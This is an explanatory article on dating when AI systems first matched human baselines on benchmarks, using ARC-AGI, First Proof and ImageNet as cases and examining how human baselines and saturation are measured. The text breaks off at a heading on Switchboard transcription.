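# How to determine when an AI system first reached the human level on a benchmark

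## What it means to say that a benchmark was solved

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The public often hears about progress in AI through claims that a system "solved" a benchmark, or "passed the human level" on it, on a certain date. Two careful people working from the same records can often date the event differently, or disagree about whether it has happened. For instance, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for one model on the same hidden puzzle games, with the main difference being the software around the model.

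### The parts of a benchmark

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) describes a benchmark as test data and a metric that a research community adopts together as its shared way of comparing methods. The metric is a formula that counts each answer as a success or failure and summarises the results over the whole test set as a score.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) distinguishes a benchmark's task, its metric and the phenomenon it is meant to measure, using GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths word problems, as an example. The task is to write a short answer to each problem. The metric is exact match, which counts any answer that differs from the key as wrong. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. People usually use GSM8K scores to support claims about reasoning, but a score only measures how often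 a system's answers to these word problems match the key.

The test set has to be separate from the model's training data, a condition that *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) includes in its definition. If test tasks or answers get into the training data (contamination), the score can rise without any gain in ability. Some maintainers therefore keep their tasks private. Others use a semi-private set, which they never publish but do show to commercial models during testing. Maintainers also sometimes fix faulty tasks and scoring code, so a score applies to one version of the benchmark, meaning the exact state of the tasks and code on the day of the test.

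Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines useful terms for describing how a test is run. A trial is one attempt at a task, and a grader is the logic that scores it. The evaluation harness is the software that assigns the tasks, records the runs and totals the results. The agent harness, often called just "the harness", is the software that lets a model act by processing inputs, managing tool calls and returning results. Testing an "agent" means testing a model and an agent harness together. When one model has two very different scores, as Astra does, the agent harness is a natural place to look first for an explanation.

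The number of trials matters too, because a model's output varies from run to run. A model with a 75% chance of success on each attempt at any task scores 75% on single attempts. It scores about 98% if the metric gives credit when any one of three attempts works, and about 42% if all three have to work. If people score 80% on the same test, the model is above the human level under the any-of-three rule and below it under the other two, and few headlines would mention which rule was used.

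That 80% would be the human baseline, the score that someone has assigned to people on the benchmark. Many benchmarks don't come with one. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks and found a comparison with a human baseline in 32.4% of them. For the rest, anyone who wants to claim "human level" has to get the human score from another source. Machine scores can also come from different sources. A self-reported score comes from the system's developer, while a verified score comes from a test that the benchmark's maintainers or another outside party ran or checked.

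### Four claims behind one word

In its weakest sense, "solved" means only that a system beat the previous record (set a new "state of the art"). Beating the record doesn't show how the system compares with people or how much of the test it still gets wrong. A system can hold the record with 12% on a test where most people get 95%.

Saying that scores have levelled off, that a system has reached the human baseline, and that a system has come near the maximum score are three different claims. Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), an interview about the yearly AI Index from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives examples of the first two. On ImageNet, a large image-recognition test, the best accuracy levelled off at 91% in 2021, rising by only 0.1 percentage points the year after. On a test of open-ended questions about pictures, the top system scored 84.3%, which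 was above the human baseline of about 80% but still well short of the maximum. A system can also be close to the maximum and still below the human level, as when it scores 97% on a test where people score 99%.

The highest score anyone can realistically reach on a benchmark may be below 100%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* puts that maximum at around 90% for SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software bugs. On other benchmarks, scores at or near 100% are possible. OpenAI's launch announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark and 100% on a security test called ExploitBench.

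The strongest claim is that a system has mastered the ability the test stands for. A score alone cannot establish this, because the test also needs construct validity, meaning that its score is good evidence about that ability. Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of the articles they reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity. One of their examples is AIME, a school mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to handle by hand, so a high score would not predict how a model does with large numbers.

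Raji and colleagues argue that no finite dataset can stand for something as broad as "language understanding", because every dataset is specific and made in a particular context. This seems right for broad abilities but much less so for narrow ones. They note that shared tests began with narrow tasks such as speech recognition, where one can check whether the test resembles the work. So how well a high score supports the claim that a system has "mastered" an ability depends a great deal on how broad an ability the speaker means. For example, ARC Prize finds that Astra surpassed human parity by the benchmark's measure of efficiency, but declines to call the model an artificial general intelligence.

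### The crossing date as a formula

Of the four claims, reaching the human baseline is the one that most clearly calls for a date. The date can be written as

t* = min{ t : S(t) ≥ h }

S(t) is the best score known at time t, and h is the threshold, the score a system must reach for the benchmark to count as solved. The crossing is the first result at or above h, and t* is the crossing date. S(t) rises in steps and falls only if somebody withdraws or corrects a result.

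Suppose the best known AI score on a test is 68% in the spring, 72% from 10 June and 79% from 2 September. If the human level is set at 70%, AI first reached it on 10 June. If it is set at 75%, the date is 2 September, so a five-point disagreement about how well people do moves the date by twelve weeks. If it is set at 80%, AI has not reached it yet.

Sources can define the **threshold, h**, differently, even for the same benchmark. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports that in 2024 it first tested a model that surpassed biology PhD holders on its own set of biology questions. The report's text gives the experts' average as 40–50%, but a chart caption gives the baseline as 38% and counts professionals with equivalent experience as experts. A model that scored 39% would therefore exceed the baseline in the caption but not the one in the text. On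 ARC-AGI-3, the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the players who completed it, so players who gave up are not counted. The rules of a prize or forecasting question can also set a threshold that isn't based on human performance.

**The best score, S,** could cover any model with any harness, only models on sale to the public, or only verified scores. It must also refer to a single version of the benchmark. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a review of an earlier set of forecasts, notes that OpenAI's Operator scored 38% on the original version of OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, but 31% on the corrected version. A curve that joins results from both versions would mix a change in the test with changes in the systems.

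The time t could be the day a developer runs the test, announces the score, or releases the model, or the day an outside party confirms the score. "Known at time t" also depends on who has to know, because a developer can keep a result private for months. The UK AI Security Institute's wording makes clear that its date is that of its own test, and the model may well have been able to pass earlier.

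The definition must also specify whether the AI's score has to equal or exceed the human score (≥) or strictly exceed it (>). A tie counts as a crossing only with ≥, so the choice is roughly between "reached" and "surpassed".

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer distinguish between good systems, though people often use "saturated" as if it were a stronger word for "human-level". *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation as the point where the top models' scores are statistically alike and close to the benchmark's ceiling. If the scores have bunched together far below the ceiling, the paper calls this stagnation, which better models may end. The definition deliberately omits human performance, on the grounds that human baselines are often missing or inconsistently measured.

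To put a number on saturation they take the five best scores on a benchmark. They divide the gap between the first and the fifth by the gap's standard error (the size of difference that chance alone would typically produce), call the result R, and compute

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is near 1 when the top five scores are close together and near 0 when they are far apart. On Math-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the top five scores range from 98.2% to 99.2%. Akhtar and colleagues put the standard error at 3.4 points, which gives an R of about 0.30 and an index of 0.92, in their "very high" band. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder collection of expert questions, the top five scores span 11.4 points and the index is 0.22.

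Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 text benchmarks, and very high saturation in 14 of those. This count is less reliable than their ranking of the benchmarks because it depends heavily on how they calculate the standard error. To keep huge test sets from dominating, they use the square root of the number of questions as the sample size, so the 500 problems of Math-500 count as about 22. With the full 500 in the same formula, the standard error would be about 0.7 points and the saturation index about 0.14, which is in the "low" band (although a one-point gap would still be within the usual 95% margin of error). When they counted every question in full as a sensitivity check, the ranking hardly changed (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band.

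The index treats the best observed score as the ceiling, so it doesn't test the second condition separately. LiveBench, which its maintainers update regularly to limit contamination, has an index value of 0.99 with top scores of around 79%, and Akhtar and colleagues interpret this as stagnation. Scores on some of the 29 benchmarks have probably stalled for now, although those benchmarks are not close to exhausted.

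Saturation was most consistently associated with a benchmark's age and the size of its test set. Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. The age trend is modest and not statistically significant on its own: 42.9% of benchmarks released in the previous two years were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference, but this is weak evidence that secrecy doesn't help, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. The finding that multiple-choice tests do no worse than open-ended ones is better supported, since it compares groups of 28 and 31 benchmarks.

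One result is enough to show that an AI system has reached the human level, and later results can't undo it. Saturation depends on the scores of a group of models, and it can end if a new kind of model scores well above the rest. A benchmark can become saturated before or after a system reaches the human level on it. OpenAI describes Astra's 98% on FrontierMath as saturation, but under the definition in Akhtar and colleagues, a single model's score can't establish that. If the next four models scored 60%, the benchmark would still separate systems very well. "Solved" fits best when a benchmark is saturated and also valid, meaning that it really did measure the task, and Akhtar and colleagues allow the word in that case.

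### Who relies on these dates

Anyone who draws a human baseline on a trend chart needs a date for when AI scores crossed it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) plots each year's best score as a percentage of the human baseline, so changing the baseline shifts the whole curve and the point where it passes 100%.

Forecasters use the dates to check old predictions and to make new ones. Epoch AI, for example, compared a median forecast of 88% on SWE-bench Verified for 2025 with the actual 81%. One of the two methods in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* starts with a forecast of when RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, will saturate, and then adds the time needed to get from there to a system that can do the real work of a top engineer. A six-month error in the saturation date therefore shifts the final date by six months.

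Policy bodies are the third audience. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, written for governments and the public, states that AI is rapidly surpassing expert baselines. In slides on its saturation study, the EvalEval Coalition (2026) lists Article 51 of the EU's AI Act among the decisions that benchmarks drive. That article sets out when a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk, a classification that gives the developer extra legal duties.

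## How human baselines are measured and who is tested

The threshold h in the formula for the crossing date is usually a human baseline, and most human baselines come from experiments. Researchers recruit people, choose the conditions under which they attempt some of the benchmark's tasks, and turn their answers into one number. Different choices can produce very different numbers. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles, published human scores include both 64% and 98%.

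It is often hard to find out which choices the researchers made. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines for AI models using a checklist they drew up for designing, running and reporting such experiments. They concluded that the usual methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure the difference between human and AI performance reliably. Some claims of "super-human" performance would hold even with a better baseline, because the system leads by so much. Claims about when a system first matched humans are less secure, because a change of a few points in the baseline can change the date.

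### From recruitment to a single score

SuperGLUE, a collection of ten tests of natural language understanding (NLU) in English, shows how much the steps for measuring a human baseline can vary within one benchmark. By 2023 the best systems had beaten the human baseline on six of the ten. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Declerck and colleagues, 2023) traced where the human scores had come from.

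Human baselines have come from very different groups of people. Four native speakers supplied the baseline for MultiRC, a reading-comprehension test. The baseline for ReCoRD, another reading test, came from 2,257 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

Researchers often train and screen the people they recruit. For six of the ten tests, SuperGLUE's creators gave workers 30 practice examples and admitted only those who scored at or above the median on them. The resulting baselines describe roughly the better half of the crowdworkers who tried out. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), which also uses grid puzzles, describes milder screening. Its creators mixed in some minimal puzzles as attention checks and excluded people who did not seem to be trying or following the instructions. Excluding these people makes sense if the baseline should measure ability,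 but it also raises the human score, so the baseline depends on how strictly researchers screen.

Pay for the workers who set SuperGLUE's human baselines ranged from $3.60 an hour on ReCoRD to $23.75 on the six tests with the practice round. Tedeschi and colleagues suspect that low pay pulled some of the human scores down. That seems likely, but the tests also differed in difficulty, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of pay. The best systems also beat the well-paid workers on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, by 92.4% to 89.0%.

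Human scores also depend on time limits and tools. Workers answering questions from SQuAD, a reading test based on Wikipedia articles, were advised to finish five questions in two minutes. A later version allowed about a minute per question. People given several hours would presumably make fewer mistakes. Access to a search engine could matter even more on a test of knowledge.

Because testing people is slow and expensive, researchers often test them on only a sample of the tasks but test AI systems on all of them. The human score on BoolQ comes from 100 questions, about 3% of the test set. With so few questions, a score of 89% has a margin of error of about six points either way. The best system's lead of 3.4 points could therefore be due to which 100 questions happened to be in the sample.

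Finally, the researchers have to combine the answers. Most of SuperGLUE's baselines use majority voting, in which the most common answer counts as the human answer. This can raise the score a lot. If five people each get 80% of yes-or-no questions right, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. The gain is usually smaller in practice because a confusing question misleads many people at once. On WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the researchers averaged individual scores instead and got 80%, so that baseline measures a typical person rather than a group.

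The human baseline for the first version of SQuAD treats one worker's answer as the human prediction and compares it with the other workers' answers. Tedeschi and colleagues think this method probably understates human ability.

Mistakes in the official answers can lower human scores as well. One SuperGLUE passage explains that washing your hair with shower gel works about as well as using moisturising shampoo. The question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and the official answer is "true", so a careful reader who answers "false" loses the point. An AI system trained on many similar examples may do better, because it can learn accidental patterns that link questions to official answers.

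Tedeschi and colleagues conclude that there was no good evidence for claims of superhuman language understanding, or for the opposite claim. Most of the faults they list lower the human score, but screening and majority voting raise it, so it is unclear whether careful baselines would have given later crossing dates. They recommend that benchmark creators publish each person's answers. Researchers trying to date a crossing could then compute the average, the best score and the majority vote, and see how the date changes.

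*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, how they recruited them, and how the human test differed from the AI test. If the human score is not a mean, or not the same measure as the AI score, it asks them to explain why.

Some benchmark creators borrow human scores from earlier research instead of testing people themselves. *CogArena* (2026), which puts AI agents through versions of psychology experiments, takes 27 of its 31 numerical baselines from published work. Its creators warn that the pictures in their visual recognition task are probably easier than the photographs in the original study. If so, people would likely beat the listed human score on the new task, and comparing AI systems with that score would make them look better than they should. The creators plan to replace the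 borrowed baselines by testing people on the benchmark's versions of the tasks.

### Average person, expert, best performer or panel

However well researchers run an experiment, they still have to choose which humans the baseline should represent. The average score of ordinary people shows how a system compares with a person picked roughly at random. This works well for tests that need no special training, such as ARC-AGI-3, whose baseline comes from 486 members of the public. On a test of specialist knowledge, it sets a very low bar because most people would be guessing.

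The average score of experts is a better guide to whether a system can match people who do such work for a living. But it requires deciding who counts as an expert, and that choice can matter. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, gives two different expert baselines for its biology questions.

In games, the usual comparison is with the best performer. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had to beat Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, and few people would have been impressed by a win against an average player. Tedeschi and colleagues point out that language researchers often compare their systems with a much vaguer "human baseline".

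A panel baseline pools several people, and counts a task as solved by humans if enough of them solve it. Panel scores can be far higher than the scores of the people on the panel. Suppose ten people each have a 50% chance of solving any given task, independently of one another. For each task there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely patterns of success and failure. In one of these patterns nobody solves the task, and in ten of them exactly one person does. The chance that at least two people solve it is therefore

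1 − 11/1024 ≈ 98.9%

So results from a group of people who average 50% support the statement that humans can solve nearly every task. On a test with 100 such tasks, the average person would score 50%, the best of the ten about 58%, and the panel about 99%. An AI system that scored 70% would be well above every individual and well below the panel.

This calculation assumes that all tasks are equally hard. Suppose instead that each person has a 90% chance on half of the tasks and a 10% chance on the other half. The average is still 50%, but only about 26% of the hard tasks would be solved by at least two people, and the panel would score about 63%. A panel score near 100% is therefore decent evidence that a test contains few tasks that almost nobody can do. This only holds if the researchers fixed the list of tasks before they tested people.

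### Two human levels on ARC-AGI-1

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the contest built around these puzzles, two people scored 97% and 98% on the original private set, and together they solved every puzzle. ARC Prize's leaderboard has listed 98% as the score of a "human panel", but *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that this was one person's score.

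*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) tested far more people. It recruited 946 Mechanical Turk workers for the 400 puzzles of the public evaluation set. Most of the workers got five puzzles each, with no time limit and three attempts per puzzle, for $10 and a possible $1 bonus. On average, they solved 64.2% within three attempts, 60.2% within two (the number AI systems get), and 47.8% on the first.

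About a quarter of the workers quit before finishing. Counting all their missing puzzles as failures lowers the three-attempt average to 55.9%, and counting them as successes raises it to 68.9%. LeGris and colleagues consider both extremes unrealistic, but the range is wide enough that it could change the date at which an AI system is judged to have reached the human level. They also found that, for 98.8% of the puzzles, at least one of the roughly ten people who tried the puzzle solved it. The same workers therefore had an average score of 64% and a pooled score of 99%, much as in the panel calculation.

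Differences between the puzzles probably don't explain why the two early testers did so much better than the crowd. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the public evaluation puzzles have generally proved easier than the private ones, which should have helped the crowd. It seems more likely that the two testers were unusually able or motivated, and that 98% is the score of a strong performer while 64% is that of a modestly paid volunteer from the internet. According to the paper, people at the higher end of the intelligence distribution could solve over 97% of the puzzles without much effort.

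In late 2024 a preview version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% on the semi-private set in the cheaper of two settings and 88% in the other. Chollet and colleagues describe this as the first time that AI surpassed the "nominal human baseline". The model passed the crowd average but scored well below the two testers. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 98.5% on 9 June 2026, so a system had passed the testers' scores by then. The crossing date for ARC-AGI-1 can therefore move by as much as a year and a half depending on the baseline.

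### Three human levels on ARC-AGI-2

The ARC Prize Foundation ran its own experiment for ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to ARC-AGI-1. Between November 2024 and May 2025, 407 people took part in 90-minute sessions in a conference room, working alone at computers. They received $115–150 for taking part and $5 for each task they solved. A candidate task could enter the benchmark only if at least two people solved it within their first two attempts. For the minority of tasks with several test grids, solving one grid was enough at this stage.

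ARC Prize lists the human score on ARC-AGI-2 as 100%, which means that every puzzle in the benchmark was solved by at least two people. ARC Prize guaranteed this result by leaving out the puzzles that did not meet this standard. The LessWrong post estimates from a chart that there were more than 300 of these. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* says they could be used to build an even harder benchmark. The post's author does not know of anyone who has scored 100% on the 120 semi-private puzzles.

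The two-person rule is a useful quality check because ARC Prize wants puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI, so it has to confirm that people can solve each one. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* page explains that people had two attempts to match the rule for AI systems. The systems get two attempts because some puzzles are deliberately ambiguous and may take a second guess. But on a leaderboard, next to the scores of individual AI systems, 100% looks like a score that one person got.

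Some very hard puzzles also pass the check. If only one person in nine can solve a puzzle, there is a 26% chance that at least two of nine testers will solve it.

The average participant's score is hard to determine. Chollet and colleagues report that people solved 62% of the test grids they attempted, including grids from puzzles that were left out of the benchmark. They also report averages of 66% and 75%, calculated by aggregating the attempts in other ways. According to the LessWrong post, ARC Prize's website has listed an average of 60% without making clear which puzzles it covers. The post argues that the 75% figure mostly reflects the easier public training puzzles. For the semi-private set, the post's author reads from a chart that an average of 4.8 people solved each puzzle. ARC Prize had said that about nine or ten people attempted each one, so the post estimates that the average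 score was at most 4.8/9, or about 53%.

This is a rough estimate. An earlier version of the post used the private set, which had about 4.3 solvers per puzzle, and arrived at an average below 50%. The number of people who attempted each puzzle is also uncertain, because Chollet and colleagues say only that it was between two and ten. If ten people attempted each puzzle, 4.8 solvers would mean an average of 48%, and if eight did, 60%. ARC Prize has since released the data from its human tests, so it should be possible to calculate the average exactly.

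All these averages probably understate what the participants could have done. ARC Prize counted looking at a task for more than five seconds as an attempt. Participants had 90 minutes and earned $5 per solution, so, as the LessWrong post notes, they could make more money by skipping the hard puzzles than by working on them. Someone who skipped a puzzle after ten seconds would have lowered the human average.

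The table shows when AI systems passed three of these levels on the semi-private set.

| Human level | What it measures | First AI score found at or above it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 53% | Estimated average participant, semi-private puzzles | 54%, Poetiq's software with Gemini 3 Pro | By December 2025 |
| 60% | Average given on ARC Prize's website, puzzle set unclear | 69%, Claude Opus 4.6 (weak source) | February 2026 |
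| 100% | At least two people solved every puzzle | None; the best score is 95.8%, by GPT-6.2 | Not reached by late November 2026 |

There is good evidence that AI has reached the 53% level. ARC Prize (2025) verified a score of 54% for Poetiq, a start-up whose software makes a model check and refine its answers, compared with 31% for Gemini 3 Pro alone. According to the LessWrong post, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also passed the average person, but its quoted score is 52.9%, so this holds only if the true average is slightly below 53%.

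The date for the 60% level is much less certain. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reported on 25 December that Poetiq had reached 75% with GPT-5.2, and called this well beyond human level. That score was on the public puzzles, which developers can study in advance. The February date for the semi-private set comes from AI Stats' *ARC-AGI-2* table, which also lists a score of 80% for GPT-4.5, a model from February 2025. That score can't be right, because the best score Chollet and colleagues knew of in May 2025 was 3%. ARC Prize's own list shows only that a system had passed 60% by 9 June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2%.

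The later scores also help explain why the human average was so low. The LessWrong post says that the puzzles might be hard, or that many of them might have several equally good answers, in which case even a perfect solver would often miss the intended one. It also predicted that no system would ever score above 95%. GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% in November 2026, which suggests that nearly all the puzzles have an intended answer that a good enough solver can find, and that people mostly failed because the puzzles were hard or they gave up early.

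### GPQA, MMLU and First Proof

GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Its creators measured expert performance by having specialists answer questions that others in their field had written. The expert score therefore combines the results of people who each worked within their own field, and a system that matches it across all three sciences has done what probably none of those experts could do alone. The creators also used the experts' answers to decide which questions to keep, so the human score depends partly on that selection, as it does for ARC-AGI-2.

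For MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers dozens of school, university and professional subjects, the usual "expert" score is an estimate. No group of experts sat the whole test. Its creators used the scores of top test-takers on real exams where available, and made educated guesses for the other subjects. Such an estimate can be reasonable, but nobody can calculate its margin of error. STREAM asks developers who use expert judgement in place of a human test to describe how they obtained it and to justify the comparison.

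In First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on research problems, the human score follows entirely from how the organisers chose the problems. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the round whose results came out in June 2026. The organisers collected ten problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research but had not yet published. Four AI systems then had 24 hours to solve all ten without human help, and 30 experts graded the anonymised answers.

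The best system was ProofCouncil, which a team mostly from ETH Zurich had built around several commercial models. The editors judged six of its solutions to be essentially flawless or to need only minor revisions. Errors in OpenAI's service kept it from answering another problem. Abouzaid and colleagues find it plausible that ProofCouncil would otherwise have solved that problem too, which may be why Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gave the result as "six or seven" out of ten.

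The human score of ten out of ten was guaranteed, because a problem could enter the set only if its contributors already had a proof. Many people still took the result as a defeat for AI. Castelvecchi (2026) reported it in Nature under the headline *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, and The Aperiodical (2026), a mathematics news site, noted that "humans solved all problems".

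The organisers did not give the ten problems to any mathematician as a test. The problems came from fields as different as computability theory and von Neumann algebras, and the contributors had spent between a few hours and several months on theirs. Richard Schwartz, who contributed a geometry problem, wrote that someone unfamiliar with his earlier work might spend years on it. A single mathematician with 24 hours would almost certainly solve fewer than ten, and quite possibly fewer than six.

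The selection also made the test harder for AI. Before the organisers settled on the ten problems, the contributors tried them on several leading models, with a 30-minute limit, and the models solved none. Two other candidate problems were dropped because a model had found a short route to the answer through existing literature. This was sensible because the organisers wanted problems that needed new ideas, but it left only problems that humans had solved and those models had failed, so a human lead was likely from the start.

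A fairer comparison would apply the same rule to both sides. The human score counts a problem as solved if any mathematician solved it. If a problem likewise counts for AI when any system solved it, AI scored seven out of ten in June. In October 2026 First Proof tested five systems on ten new problems, which mathematicians had again already solved. First Proof (2026) reports that the best system, ProofCouncil, answered nine correctly, and that at least one system solved each of the ten, leaving aside faults in citation and exposition. By this rule, AI matched the human score in October 2026, though no single system did. AI can't do better than a tie on this kind of test, because mathematicians have already solved every problem. Nobody has measured how many of the problems a typical research mathematician would solve.

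## Human baselines that were revised after a machine passed them

Researchers sometimes remeasure the human level on a test after a machine has passed it. They did this for three well-known tests in image recognition, speech transcription and translation. In each case, researchers at Microsoft had reported that their system matched or surpassed people, but people fared better in later measurements. The new measurements put the date when a machine first reached the human level ten months later for speech and about five years or more later for images. For translation, they cast doubt on the original date but don't establish a new one.

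### ImageNet and one annotator's 5.1%

ImageNet is a collection of over 14 million photographs sorted into more than 20,000 categories. A yearly contest that began in 2010 used 1,000 of these categories. Systems got five guesses per image, and the top-5 error was the share of images for which none of the five matched the official label. Lower error is better, so the first system to reach the human level is the first whose top-5 error is equal to or below the human rate.

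The human baseline for ImageNet comes from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), by the contest's organisers, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues. They built a web page that showed a test image beside the list of 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each category. Untrained people often missed the right answer because they didn't know the category existed, so the organisers relied on two people who had practised. One practised on 500 images and labelled 1,500 test images, with an error rate of 5.1%. The other practised on 100 images and labelled 258 test images, with an error rate of 12.0%. The 5.1% figure became "the human level". Karlsson, in *No, AI is not Better Than Humans at Image Recognition*, identifies the person who achieved it as Andrej Karpathy, then a graduate student at Stanford.

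In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported an error rate of 4.94% for a combination of six neural networks. The contest's server calculated the score because the test labels were secret. He, Zhang and colleagues believed this was the first published case of a system surpassing humans on the challenge. They warned that the result did not make machine vision better than human vision in general, because machines still made obvious mistakes with everyday objects.

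The system led Karpathy by 0.16 percentage points, or about two images in 1,500. Russakovsky and colleagues had found that about five of those 1,500 images had the wrong official label. Karpathy's score also has a margin of error of about 1.1 points either way. The result is good evidence that the system was close to his level, but it can't show which of the two was better.

Other human scores on the same metric give quite different dates. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) adds an informal test of five people without such training, whose median error was 19%. The organisers also calculated a combined score for their two annotators on 204 images both had labelled, counting an image as correct if either got it right.

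| Human top-5 error | Whose score it is | Machine result at or below it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | Median of five untrained people | 16.4%, AlexNet | 2012 |
| 12.0% | Annotator with 100 practice images | 11.7%, Clarifai | 2013 |
| 5.1% | Annotator with 500 practice images | 4.94%, He and colleagues | February 2015 |
| 2.4% | Either annotator correct | 2.25%, SENet | By 2017 |

The 2.4% is probably too low for the whole test, because the 204 images seem to have been easier than average. GoogLeNet, which won the 2014 contest, had an error rate of 4.9% on them and 6.7% overall. But Karpathy thought he might have got down to about 3% without his "silly errors", so 5.1% was not the limit of what a trained person could do either.

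### New images and new labels for ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested whether models would score as well on new photographs. They repeated the original procedure as closely as they could, taking pictures from the same website and a similar period and paying crowdworkers to check them. They then ran existing models on 10,000 new images. The best model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, which was between the winning scores of 2013 and 2014, so the drop cancelled about five years of progress.

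Recht and colleagues concluded that the models scored lower on the new images because those images were slightly harder, not because researchers had tuned the models to the old ones. If tuning were the cause, the newest models, which were the product of the most tuning, should have improved little over older models on the new images. Instead, the ranking of the models hardly changed, and each extra point of top-1 accuracy (one guess per image) on the old images went with about 1.1 points on the new ones. When the researchers built a test set from only the easiest of their candidate images, the models got almost exactly their original scores.

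The best model still got 90% of the new images right, so Karlsson goes too far in interpreting the drop as showing that the models are good only at the specific images in ImageNet. The study couldn't show how the models compared with people, because nobody had yet tested people on the new images.

In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) tested people on ImageNet photographs and also changed the metric. Each photograph has one official label, even if it shows a desk, a screen and a mouse, so a model that answers "screen" may be marked wrong if it gets only one guess. Allowing five guesses can be too lenient, because ImageNet has five kinds of turtle and a model that sees a turtle can name all five. Shankar and colleagues instead used multi-label accuracy, which allows one guess and accepts any label that is correct for the image. To find the correct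 labels, three of them spent three months judging 182,597 predictions that 72 models had made on about 40,000 images. About 18% of the original images they checked had more than one correct label.

Five of the researchers then trained for the test. They practised on difficult groups of animals, wrote a labelling guide and consulted a judge of dog competitions. Each labelled 1,000 original and 1,000 new images, which typically took 36 hours in total.

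| Multi-label accuracy | Original images | New images |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the five people | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Average of the five | 95.2% | 94.6% |
| Highest of the five | 97.3% | 96.7% |
| Best model tested | 95.5% | 89.6% |

All five people scored 3 to 9 points higher than the models of early 2015, so by this measure those models had not reached the human level. The best model in the table, from 2019 or 2020, was trained on a billion extra images from Instagram. It scored slightly above the five people's average on the original images but below all five of them on the new images.

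Shankar and colleagues describe the best models of 2020 as on par with their best labeller. They also report that this person's lead on the original images was statistically significant (p = 0.037), meaning that a difference this large would turn up by chance about 4% of the time if the person and the models were equally good. This is fairly weak evidence of a human lead, because they chose the best of five people after seeing the scores.

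The people did worst on animals. All five got the same ten images wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. On the 590 object categories, the best people scored above 99%, while the best model scored 95% on the original images and 89% on the new ones. Much of the machines' apparent superiority in 2015 may therefore have come from recognizing dog breeds.

This baseline also has limitations. The five people tested were the researchers themselves, and three of them had seen the test images while preparing the labels. They waited six months before training, and the two who had not seen the images also beat the best model, so memory probably doesn't explain the result. But few people would train this hard to label photographs, and these scores set a much higher standard than Karpathy's score after practicing on 500 images.

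*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the models' drop on the new images to photographs with several valid labels. This can't be the whole explanation, because the models that Shankar and colleagues tested still lost 5 to 8 points when any valid label counted as correct, while the people's scores stayed within one point.

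The labels have continued to change. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) had five people assess each proposed label for the 50,000 validation images, and discarded 3,163 images because no label survived. Those images were 6% of the set, which is more than Karpathy's whole error rate. By 2022 the best models had passed 97% multi-label accuracy, according to *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022). Its reviewers found that nearly half of the remaining "mistakes" were correct, and considered about another 40% obviously wrong. Models had therefore roughly caught up with the best of the five people on the original images by 2022, though nobody rescored the people with the updated labels.

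The contest dropped its classification track after 2017, when the winning error rate was 2.25%. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still gives the old human baseline of about 5% error, and names ResNet, which won the contest in 2015, as the first system to beat it. The ResNet paper appeared in December 2015, ten months after the earlier paper by He and colleagues.

### Two measurements of human transcription on Switchboard

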